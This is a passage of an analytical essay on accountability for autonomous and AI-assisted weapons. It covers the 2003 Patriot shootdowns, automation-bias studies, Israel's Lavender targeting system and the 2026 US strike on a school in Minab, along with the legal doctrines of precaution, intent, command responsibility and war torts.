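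Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, would replace the term. They argue that "control" assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them, and that "command" describes better what officers will do as machines become more capable. They draw on Australian military doctrine, in which a commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, while control is a narrower authority over how others carry out orders. Many Western armed forces already say that they practise mission command, under which a commander states the purpose and the acceptable risk and leaves subordinates to work out the method. (The United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons has also moved away from "meaningful human control", to wording about human judgement and control.)

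The proposal helps with accountability because command attaches responsibility to an office, so an officer can't escape it by showing that she didn't choose the target. But the charge of micromanagement doesn't fit Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, since a system can track people's reasons without anyone approving its individual actions. Mission command among humans also depends on trust, shared understanding and the fact that a subordinate can go to prison for killing prisoners, none of which applies to a machine. Baum and colleagues make a similar point about delegation in general. A manager can ask an employee whether she sees why something matters and correct her if she doesn't, but talking to an AI agent doesn't guarantee that its underlying dispositions will change. Putting an officer in command therefore establishes who is accountable for the aircraft, but doesn't ensure that it will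 spare the prisoners.

### A claimed proof that accountability is impossible

Tibebu and Shemtaga make a much stronger claim than Matthias or Sparrow. They say they have proved that no way of dividing responsibility among individuals can be legitimate when AI agents are autonomous enough and work in a feedback loop with people. More transparency or auditing wouldn't help unless it also reduced the agents' autonomy.

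They represent responsibility for an outcome as shares that must meet four conditions. Only those who causally affected the outcome may have a share. Nobody's share may exceed the probability with which they could foresee the outcome, given what they did and knew. At least one share must be more than trivial. The shares must add up to 1, so that no responsibility is left over.

The calculation is short. For each AI agent in the loop, multiply two numbers between 0 and 1: how often it acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, and how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. Call the smallest of these products Λ. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that nobody in the loop can foresee the outcomes that the loop produces with a probability above 1 − Λ. If the smallest loop containing both people and AI agents has *n* members, their shares can't add up to more than *n*(1 − Λ). This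 is less than 1 whenever

Λ > 1 − 1/*n*.

If the group has three members and Λ is 0.7, each member's share can be at most 0.3. The shares then add up to at most 0.9, which leaves at least a tenth of the responsibility unassigned.

The theorem does not apply to Sparrow's aircraft. The officer gives an order, the aircraft leaves and drops its bombs, and nothing it does reaches her in time to affect what she does next. Tibebu and Shemtaga say that without such a feedback loop, responsibility can always be fully divided, however autonomous the machine is. The best-known example of a responsibility gap would therefore be a case in which accountability is possible.

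This is less reassuring than it sounds, because they allow machines to hold shares of the responsibility. They recommend making each participant's share proportional to its foresight, so an aircraft that knew exactly what it was doing would bear most of it. This leaves Sparrow's problem unsolved, because he argued that holding a machine responsible is no use to anybody.

The limit on foresight is the weakest of the assumptions. Suppose a man loads one round into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at someone and kills him. He could foresee the death with a probability of one in six, so his share of the responsibility can be at most one sixth. Nobody else did anything, yet the shares have to add up to 1, so the conditions conflict even with no AI and no loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga avoid this below their threshold by requiring that the foresight of everyone who contributed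 add up to at least 1, which it doesn't here. Most people would say the man is entirely responsible because he knowingly took the risk, and Simpson and Müller say much the same about whoever deploys a weapon.

The proof, as the main text sketches it, also has a problem. Tibebu and Shemtaga show that the people in the loop have limited information about the outcome, and infer that they can foresee it only with limited probability. This doesn't follow. Suppose a drone kills civilians on 19 flights out of 20, and the people in the loop have no information beforehand about which flights will be harmless. They can all still foresee, with a probability of 0.95, that the next flight will kill civilians.

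The formula also makes full accountability easier to achieve as more people join a loop, because each new member brings another allowance of foresight. The threshold is 0.5 for a loop of two, about 0.67 for three and 0.9 for ten. This result is odd because it is usually harder to find the person responsible for something in a large organisation.

The computational tests don't resolve these objections. Tibebu and Shemtaga generated 3,000 artificial groups and found that accountability failed exactly where the formula predicted, but they state that this checks only the model's internal consistency. They also invented the figures in their worked examples, and none of the examples, as first described, crosses the threshold. A group of eight trading agents and ten human staff comes closest, with a Λ of 0.621 against a threshold of about 0.667, and crosses it only after they raise the agents' autonomy.

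The theorem shows that a strict cap on each person's share of responsibility can't always be combined with a requirement that the shares add up to the whole. Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge that the impossibility "dissolves entirely" if a group can be responsible as a group, as an air force might be for a weapon that it bought, tested and launched. Courts don't require the shares to add up to the whole either, since under joint and several liability each of several wrongdoers can be liable for all of a harm that can't be divided between them.

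## The Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks incoming aircraft and missiles by radar and fires guided missiles at them. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two aircraft from their own side, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing the three airmen in them. Inquiries into the shootdowns followed. People had set the goal of stopping Iraqi missiles, but the system had autonomy in execution because it classified the objects on its radar and, in one of its modes, also started the attack.

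### Permission by failing to veto

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the Patriot for the US Army over more than 35 years, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the system won't fire until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. An operator can also abort a missile in flight.

An operator can prevent a launch in either mode, but hesitating prevents it only in semi-automatic mode. In automatic mode, the system fires unless she stops it. Whoever selected automatic mode authorised the attack in advance, and the operator's silence then counts as permission. But she may be silent because she agrees, because she is confused, or because she hasn't realised that the system is about to fire, so her failure to veto the launch is poor evidence that anyone decided to hit that particular target.

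Engineers adapted the Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works lower down, where air traffic is denser and easier to misidentify. When the Army fielded it in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used that mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, which came too fast for a person to control each step. Hawley says the Army came home overconfident. He argued in 1992 for caution about automatic mode and "got nowhere".

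### The Tornado

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises an RAF board of inquiry's findings. In the early hours of 23 March, local time, the Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles. As the Tornado began its descent, at just under 18,000 feet, its flight profile met the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar.

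The Patriot crew saw a symbol on their screen for a missile coming directly towards them. Their equipment also sent the object an electronic "identification friend or foe" (IFF) challenge, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but it didn't reply. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage. They fired, and their missile hit a friendly aircraft, killing both men aboard instantly.

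The board concluded that if the crew had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and the rules of engagement let a battery fire in self-defence. This battery's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider airspace. The board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was cut off from headquarters, not that it fired automatically.

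The published summary doesn't state which mode the battery was in. The board wrote that the crew "launched the missile", which suggests they took some action to fire it, but Hawley traces both shootdowns to the Army's reliance on automatic mode. It is therefore unclear whether the crew authorized the launch or failed to stop it.

### The F/A-18

Hawley recounts that after a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. Batteries stayed in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

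On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. Two batteries told a command centre that they had detected an incoming Iraqi missile, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. There was no missile, and Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The tactical director, in charge at the battalion's command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the director only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired, killing White. Hawley thinks the director either didn't know about the mode or forgot it under pressure.

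The official summary that NBC News quotes suggests otherwise. It says the staff had to "quickly launch a countermissile", so the command centre ordered the battery to launch status. If that is right, the director authorised an attack on a missile that didn't exist, whereas if Hawley is right, nobody decided to fire. The commanders' safeguard had turned a routine readiness order into permission to fire, and nothing in the order's wording showed this.

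### What the inquiries found

The US Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, reviewed the Patriot's performance in the war. The table combines its main findings with those of the British inquiry. Neither body sorted the causes by developer, deployer and operator, so the last column is an inference.

| Finding | Inquiry | Who could have changed it |
|---|---|---|
| The criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered models from all over the world, not the ones Iraq was known to have | Ministry of Defence | Developer; the Army as deployer |
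| Protocol, displays and software suited heavy missile attacks and left operators little control | Defense Science Board | Developer; the Army |
| The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a loss of power, that the cockpit may not have displayed | Ministry of Defence | Developer of the aircraft's equipment; the RAF |
| The encrypted form of IFF performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises | Defense Science Board | US Defense Department |
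| The battery had no codes loaded for the simpler, unencrypted form of IFF | Ministry of Defence | The Army; perhaps the battery |
| Batteries had weak links to the rest of the air defence network | Both | US commanders |
| Crews learned to trust the system, and the rules of engagement didn't protect friendly aircraft well enough | Both on trust; Ministry of Defence on the rules | The Army and US commanders |
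| Return routes took no account of where the Patriots were, and instructions for flying without IFF were misleading | Ministry of Defence | Coalition air commanders; the RAF |
| The crew fired when waiting would probably have corrected the error | Ministry of Defence | Operator, though following training and rules |

Raytheon is the Patriot's prime contractor, according to the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, DOT&E. It is unclear how much responsibility the company bears for the first two rows, because the published findings don't identify who specified the criteria or who accepted them. Deployers are responsible for most of the other rows.

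The Patriot's protocol was built for heavy attack, on the assumption that most alarms would be real. In this war, the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, and the Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board estimated that the 60 or so deployed Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. At two million observations, a false alarm rate of one in a million would produce about two false alarms. With so many friendly aircraft and so few missiles, an alarm was much less likely to be real than it would have been under heavy attack.

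Hawley counts two of the Patriot's eleven engagements in the war as attacks on friendly aircraft. The other nine were all against ballistic missiles, so they gave crews no reason to believe an alarm about an anti-radiation missile.

### Who answered for it

US Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado. Nobody was charged or disciplined, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). British defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the shootdown had no single cause.

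The accounts of the second case conflict. Hawley reports that an Army board of inquiry recommended that a general reprimand the tactical director for not terminating the engagement after the launch. Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, quotes a Central Command spokeswoman as saying that "no disciplinary action was warranted". Somebody may have overruled the board, but neither account establishes this. The findings took more than 20 months to appear because the head of Central Command had asked for a review of them, and the spokeswoman didn't know its outcome. White's father, a former combat pilot, said he didn't hold the crews responsible.

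Neither inquiry's published summary mentions compensation for the families. The full Defense Science Board report is classified, and the board thought the data were often insufficient to establish exactly what had failed. Central Command's summary on the F/A-18 didn't explain the misidentification, so the public explanation depends largely on Hawley.

The British board made twelve recommendations, and the RAF's commander added three, including an IFF check on every aircraft after take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence said in 2004 that it was carrying them out. The Defense Science Board called for a fix to the IFF problem, better links between air defence systems, and a protocol that gave Patriot operators more oversight and control.

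That last recommendation is hard to follow for ballistic missiles, since speed was the reason for the automatic mode. Hawley says the mode is nearly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence an engagement under way. Adding such points would give crews an option between trusting the machine completely and switching it off. He also thinks the Army never prepared its crews to supervise the system, which is a different job from operating it. An Army general described the difficulty to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In 2017, Hawley thought the Army still hadn't fully grasped how badly Safeguard's level of automation suited the Patriot.

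### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the human operator of an automated system can similarly protect the technology's reputation. When the system fails, the nearest operator absorbs the blame, although she had little control.

One of Elish's main cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Misleading information in the control room made the operators think there was too much water, so they shut off the backup pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish accepts that the operators made things worse, but she objects that the focus on them drew attention away from the designers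 of the control room, the managers who had put off repairs, and the regulators who had let them.

The Patriot crews had little enough control to fit Elish's theory. The crew that shot down the Tornado had one minute, no view of the wider airspace and a screen showing a missile, so it had few means of discovering that the target was an aircraft. But both official inquiries put most of the blame on equipment, rules and training rather than on the crews. The press was a little harsher. The Register (2004) quoted a description of "inexperienced US troops, heavily reliant on technology", although the British board had found the crew fully trained.

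The tactical director fits the theory better. The Army's board singled him out for failing to stop a missile that he may not have meant to launch, and Hawley calls its reasoning hindsight bias. The battery crews were closer to the launchers, but he stood out because he hadn't used his veto. When a system proceeds unless someone objects, there is always someone who can be blamed for not objecting, and an investigator who knows the outcome can easily say when that person should have intervened.

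If Central Command's statements are complete, nobody was made a scapegoat, contrary to what Elish's account would lead us to expect. But clearing the operators didn't make anyone above them accountable. The published findings don't name whoever approved the broad criteria or decided that batteries should run in automatic mode. The armed forces gave a partial explanation, and nobody is known to have borne any consequences. Matthias's responsibility gap doesn't explain this, because the risk was foreseeable. Exercises had exposed the IFF problem, and Hawley had warned about the automatic mode eleven years earlier. He understood the system well enough to satisfy half of the tracing condition for meaningful human control, but he had no authority over how the Army used it.

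### Testing who trusts the machine

Hawley's account suggests that crews trusted the Patriot because the Army taught them to. Another possibility is that people are simply prone to automation bias. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* on about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

In a task similar to the one the Patriot got wrong, participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and decided whether it belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which some of the aircraft's features were hidden and they had only seven or ten seconds per picture. In most rounds they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether that adviser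 had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether the advice was right. These variations made eight conditions, and in a ninth participants received no advice.

People with almost no background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. People who got every practice round right switched after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

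Two features of the study limit what it can show about automation bias. Its main measure counts good and bad switches together, although switching isn't a mistake when the advice is correct. The fall at the top of the scale is also based on few people. Horowitz and Kahn's reported coefficients put the peak of their fitted curve at a score of about 0.42, but three quarters of participants scored below roughly 0.31. Only 25 people answered both knowledge questions correctly.

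In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the task with 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point in May 2025 and separated switches to a right answer from switches to a wrong one. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could check the answer for themselves, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%. For trials with wrong advice, the estimates are 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

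Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain the difference, but they didn't test that. The cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77% of practice answers right, while the civilians got 52%, barely better than chance. The statistical adjustment may not remove all of that advantage. AI also became far more familiar in the three years between the two surveys. Two of the three researchers ran the original study, so this isn't an independent replication.

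The cadets were no better at accepting good advice. Both groups declined to switch after correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, though some may have been confident in their first answer. Ignoring good advice from a machine can be just as deadly as following bad advice. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down.

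Participants in these experiments see the aircraft and judge it themselves before seeing the machine's answer, and their own judgement stands unless they change it. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado started with the machine's answer, which in automatic mode would have stood unless they intervened. Better-informed operators might still have asked why an anti-radiation missile was coming from that direction, but they would have been going against their training. Kahn and colleagues argue that if standing procedures tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the senior officers who set those procedures are at fault, and it is a mistake to blame the operator's bias.

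## AI-assisted target selection in Gaza and Iran

Israel's Lavender and the American Maven Smart System help military staff draw up lists of people or places to attack, but don't fire weapons themselves. An officer approves each strike, so formally a person is always in the loop, whereas the Patriot in automatic mode fired unless somebody stopped it. How much of a safeguard that approval provides depends on what the officer checks. The evidence about those checks is patchy, because most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from anonymous officers, and the Pentagon hasn't published its inquiry into the worst American targeting error of the war with Iran.

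### Lavender

*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, described the Israeli army's Lavender system, which was designed to mark suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including junior ones, as potential bombing targets. Its sources, six Israeli intelligence officers, said that the army relied almost completely on Lavender in the first weeks of the war, and that the system flagged as many as 37,000 Palestinians, and their homes, for possible air strikes.

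According to these officers, the army let them adopt Lavender's lists without checking why the system had picked a name or looking at the raw intelligence. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, only to make sure the target was a man. At that speed, a single officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days. The check would catch a woman flagged by mistake, but not a civilian man who shared a militant's name.

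Abraham reported an error rate of about 10%, and his sources said the army knew this when it approved the lists. Two of them said the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant, and on several occasions more than 100 in a strike on a senior commander. +972 also described a companion system, "Where's Daddy?", which The Conversation says alerted the military when people on Lavender's list returned home, often to their families.

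The Israeli military denied the central claims in a statement published in the Guardian, with which +972 had shared the officers' accounts (Fortune, 2024). The military said it doesn't use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people whom forces may attack. It also said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that it is lawful, and that the military doesn't strike if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage.

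The two accounts conflict over what Lavender does, but less clearly over how officers used it. An army can require independent checks by directive while its officers, under pressure to produce targets, spend 20 seconds on each target. The officers' testimony is specific and comes from several people, but outsiders can't compare it with the system's records, and no court has tested it. In the 2025 article *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Bo found no prosecutions anywhere for war crimes committed with AI-assisted targeting.

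If the officers are right, people made most of the choices that determined how many civilians would die. They decided that junior militants were worth bombing at home, and they chose which patterns of behaviour suggested that someone was a militant (Bo mentions regularly changing one's phone number). The army also set the threshold for counting someone as a Hamas operative, and one of Abraham's sources said the number of targets kept changing because it depended on that threshold.

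The limit on civilian deaths probably mattered more than Lavender's error rate. On average, one in ten strikes on people flagged by Lavender would target the wrong person. With a limit of 15 bystanders per strike, ten strikes could kill up to 150 other civilians without breaking the army's rule. Many strikes would have killed far fewer, but making Lavender perfectly accurate would not have changed the limit.

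Lavender supplied the names. A commander could explain to a court why he had chosen a particular threshold or limit, but if nobody had looked at the intelligence behind a name, nobody could explain why that man was on the list.

### The school in Minab

On Saturday 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air war against Iran, US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Saturday is a school day there. Counts of the dead range from just over 150 to about 175, most of them children. The building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base, but *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* (Kumar, 2026) cites satellite images showing that a wall went up between the school and the base in 2016.

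The fullest account of what went wrong is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation that draws on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry, who described a series of smaller failures. An analyst noticed changes to the site as early as 2019 but logged them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the building as military. Staff entered the building into Maven with other potential targets, and it came out as one of the targets recommended for the first day.

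Maven, made by the American company Palantir, combines more than 150 data inputs for commanders. The officials said it cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90%, leaving one person at US Central Command (Centcom), which carried out the strike. Nobody from those teams reviewed the school. Such reviews were routine but not mandatory, and it is unclear whether one would have caught the error.

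The officials said some Centcom staff relied too much on Maven's AI because they expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It isn't clear why they expected this. Palantir says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

Earlier reports had given AI a smaller role. Just Security wrote that officials thought an AI-assisted targeting system was unlikely to have caused the error. In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (March 2026), Marta Bo called human error the key factor. US forces had reportedly been using Anthropic's Claude within Maven during the campaign, but she thought it was unlikely to be the main cause of this error.

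These accounts are compatible. Nothing published so far shows that an AI mistook the school for a base. People had classified the building as military, the classification went out of date, and staff may have left it uncorrected because they thought Maven would catch such errors. If so, they relied on Maven for a check that it perhaps couldn't perform. Bo writes that such platforms can flag how recent their data are, in which case somebody failed to configure Maven properly. But Palantir reportedly added a tool for re-examining the underlying intelligence only after the strike, which suggests that Maven had no adequate check before.

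The Pentagon's report might settle this. The investigation began in March, and officials told Bloomberg in September that it had been all but complete for several months. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers meant to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest, though nobody had made a final decision on timing. The Pentagon says the investigation is still going on. The House and Senate defence bills contain provisions meant to force the report's release.

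### The duty to check a target

Several areas of law could apply to these attacks, and they differ in what someone has to prove. The last column of the table assumes that the attackers honestly believed they were hitting a military target.

| Rule | What someone must prove | After an honest mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to verify and take precautions | The attacker didn't do what was feasible | Still applies |
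| War crime, under the Rome Statute's general rule (Article 30) | A person acted with intent and knowledge | Usually fails |
| War crime, if recklessness is enough | A person knowingly took an unjustified risk | Depends on what that person knew |
| Command responsibility (Article 28) | Subordinates committed a crime that the commander knew or should have known about | Fails unless a subordinate committed a crime |
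| State responsibility | The state's forces broke international law | Still applies if they broke a duty |

The duty to verify targets comes from Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians and to do everything feasible to confirm that a target is military. The United States hasn't joined the protocol but accepts the duty as customary law. Kumar explains that attackers must be diligent but don't have to do everything imaginable. Under the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, forces must presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise, but poor judgement alone doesn't breach the duty.

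In *The Iranian School Strike*, the law professor Rona (2026) applies the main rules to Minab. He doubts that the attack broke the rule against deliberately targeting civilians, if the planners sincerely thought the building was military. The proportionality rule doesn't establish a violation either, because planners who expected no civilian deaths had nothing to weigh against the military advantage. But he thinks the attack almost certainly broke the duty of precaution, since a visual inspection would have shown a fence, a playground and bright murals.

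Haste is a weaker defence for senior commanders than for their staff. A junior officer with a few minutes per target may not be able to order new satellite images. The commander who planned the opening attack could have ordered them weeks earlier, or attacked fewer places on the first day. Kumar similarly notes that the duty to gather information can extend up the chain of command, because senior officers have more options. The same reasoning applies to Lavender. If the army could have given its officers more than 20 seconds per name, it can't blame a poor check on a lack of time.

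### What the attacker knew

Breaking the duty of precaution isn't automatically a war crime. Rona helped draft the Elements of Crimes that accompany the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. Rona says the statute's drafters deliberately left precaution out because they considered the standard too vague for criminal law. Prosecutors would have to prove another crime, such as intentionally directing an attack against civilians.

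Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires both intent and knowledge, unless the statute provides otherwise. A person must mean to carry out the conduct, and must either mean to cause its consequences or be aware that they will happen in the ordinary course of events. He must also be aware of the relevant circumstances, such as that a building is a school. An officer who strikes a school he believes is a barracks intends the explosion but doesn't know that he is attacking a school.

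The International Criminal Court has no jurisdiction over Minab, because neither the United States nor Iran is a member. It claims jurisdiction over crimes in Gaza because Palestine has joined its statute, though Israel disputes this. Article 30 of the statute, which generally requires intent and knowledge, could therefore matter for Lavender. An officer who approves one name, knowing that the list is wrong one time in ten, probably lacks the required knowledge, because he thinks this particular man is most likely a militant.

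But if a commander approves the method for a hundred strikes and the errors are independent, the probability that at least one strike is aimed at the wrong man is above 99.99%. He therefore knows that the method will lead to attacks on civilians, even though he can't say which strikes those will be. His lawyer would reply that every commander in a long war knows some attacks will hit the wrong people, and that a prosecutor must prove intent for a particular attack. That argument has some merit, but it is weaker if the commander knew the error rate and had a practical way to lower it.

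Some courts have accepted less than certainty. Kumar notes that in the 2003 Galić case, the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that someone who recklessly attacks civilians acts wilfully. The Italian jurist Antonio Cassese gave the example of a man who shells a town without wanting to kill civilians but takes a high and unjustifiable risk of doing so. Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough, and the US military generally takes "willfully" to mean deliberately.

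In September 2026, a fact-finding mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks in the Iranian cities of Minab and Lamerd. According to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the mission also concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile. The Daily Beast's *U.S. Suspected of War Crimes After School Missile Strike* quotes the mission's finding that the United States knew of a "substantial risk" of hitting a civilian object. The White House rejected the report, which isn't legally binding.

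A state can't be convicted of a war crime in a criminal court, so prosecutors would need to find a person who was aware of that risk. The analyst who noticed the changes in 2019 may not have helped choose the target, and the people who did may never have seen the analyst's remarks. Bo thinks the failure to verify was so obvious that the targeting staff could hardly deny having consciously accepted the risk. That conclusion seems too quick, because the murals and playground are evidence that someone could easily have discovered the mistake, but not that anybody looked.

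Relying on Maven could help the staff's defence. Someone who wrongly believes that software has checked the data may be careless, but isn't knowingly taking the risk of using unchecked data. The staff's mistaken belief would harm the defence of a superior who knew that Maven did no such check and let them go on trusting it. Investigators would therefore need to find out who had told the staff what Maven could do.

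American law may also allow a prosecution. Rona argues that the US War Crimes Act covers the attack on the school, because it incorporates a 1907 rule requiring attackers to take "all necessary steps" to spare buildings dedicated to religion, art, science or charity. The rule doesn't mention schools, so his argument depends on reading it broadly. He sees no prospect of prosecution under the present administration, but no time limit would prevent a later one.

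Earlier American cases suggest that serious punishment would be unusual. US forces hit a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. Kumar recounts that the military's inquiry found breaches of the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict but no war crimes, on the ground that the term usually means intentional acts. The people involved received minimal punishment.

### Commanders and states

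Command responsibility seems to offer a way around the problem of knowledge, because it does not require actual knowledge. Under Article 28, a commander is responsible for crimes by forces under his effective control if he knew or, in the circumstances, should have known that the forces were committing or about to commit them, and he failed to take reasonable measures to prevent the crimes, punish them or refer them for investigation.

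But the lower standard applies only to the commander. A subordinate must still have committed a crime, with the intent or knowledge that the crime requires. If every subordinate made an honest mistake, there was no crime for the commander to prevent or punish. Software can't take the subordinate's place, because it can't commit a crime. Rona says a commander could face prosecution if he should have known that his policies would lead to fatal violations of the law. Under Article 28, he could be prosecuted only if those violations were themselves crimes.

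State responsibility avoids this difficulty because it doesn't require finding a single guilty person. The out-of-date database, the unconnected log and the hurried approval all count as conduct of the United States, even if no individual knew about all three. Kumar writes that a government that breaks the laws of war must make full reparation, including compensation and rehabilitation, but this duty is hard to enforce. Rona thinks the UN Security Council and the International Court of Justice, among others, could address the case, but that both criminal and state accountability are unlikely.

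The United States sometimes pays victims without admitting wrongdoing. These payments can help a family, but the government decides whether to pay and how much, and it doesn't have to explain what happened. Matthias and Sparrow's responsibility gap concerned machines that nobody could control. At Minab, people could have prevented the mistake at several points, but it is still difficult to hold anyone accountable because criminal law requires one person to have had guilty knowledge.

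### Would human soldiers be any more accountable?

In his 2023 article *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues that critics of autonomous weapons overlook how rarely anyone answers for human mistakes. As Bo summarizes the argument, a soldier isn't a war criminal if he attacks a civilian car that he sincerely believes is an enemy tank, or if he fires a normally reliable cruise missile that malfunctions and kills civilians. On this view, the accountability gap that autonomous weapons create is a concern only if it is larger than the one that already exists.

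Heller expects the accountability gap to be smaller with machines than with human soldiers, who get frightened and angry, trust the wrong information and stick to their first impressions. If machines recognise targets more accurately, fewer civilians will die in mistakes for which nobody is punished.

Bo's reply accepts that a gap already exists but denies that it is inevitable. She draws on Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who argue that many deaths that armies call "mistakes" come from system failures that somebody could have fixed. In a long targeting process, the commander can say he relied on the information he received, and the staff can say the commander set the limits. AI adds more people to that process, such as programmers and data labelers. The Minab officials' account closely resembles this pattern.

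Her other main objection is to comparing human and machine errors. In most systems now in use, people and software influence each other, so an attack can't be neatly counted as one or the other. There are also no good statistics on human targeting errors to compare with the machine's, and a test on one set of data may not predict performance in a new war. These problems don't refute Heller, since an army could collect better statistics and compare human teams with and without the software, but he can't yet claim the advantage.

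Even if Heller is right about accuracy, the number of deaths also depends on how many strikes an army carries out. If software halves the error rate but lets the army attack three times as many targets, the number of mistaken attacks rises by half. This concern applies to systems like Maven, which are partly meant to produce targets faster.

Bo expects the law to rely more on whether people could foresee a risk and whether they failed to supervise the system. That would suit cases like Lavender, in which the reported failure was an omission. It could also put the blame on the nearest operator, a danger that Elish warned about and Bo recognizes. An officer with 20 seconds per name is easy to accuse of poor supervision, though he may have had no say in the pace. A fair rule would have to judge each person's omission by the time, information and authority they had.

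### Paying without proof of intent

Rebecca Crootof, an American legal scholar whom Bo quotes, writes that the law of armed conflict has a "built-in accountability gap". Individuals are accountable only for crimes and states only for violations of international law, so nobody has to compensate civilians harmed by a lawful attack. In *War Torts* (2022), Crootof proposes that states should have to pay for the harm their military operations cause to civilians, even if the operation was lawful and there is no proof that anyone intended the harm. A tort is a civil wrong, usually remedied by compensation.

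For Lavender, this would require Israel to compensate the families of bystanders even if it was right that the strikes were proportionate. It would also give an army a financial reason to reconsider a limit of 15 or 20 civilian deaths, because the state would have to pay for each death it permitted. The Minab families wouldn't have to prove what the targeting staff believed about Maven.

War torts can work alongside criminal law, because a state can pay for a death while prosecutors investigate whether it was a crime. If they replaced criminal law, a rich country might treat compensation as a fee for killing civilians, which would be a serious problem. Getting states to agree is a harder problem, because the countries that carry out the most air strikes would expect to pay the most and would have to accept a court or commission that could order them to pay.

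Claimants would also have to prove who caused the harm. Investigators identified the missile that hit the school in Minab as an American Tomahawk. The UN mission attributed 22 civilian deaths in Lamerd to an American strike on the same day, but Centcom denies that its forces attacked there.

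## Weapons rules: the United States directive and the Geneva text of 2026

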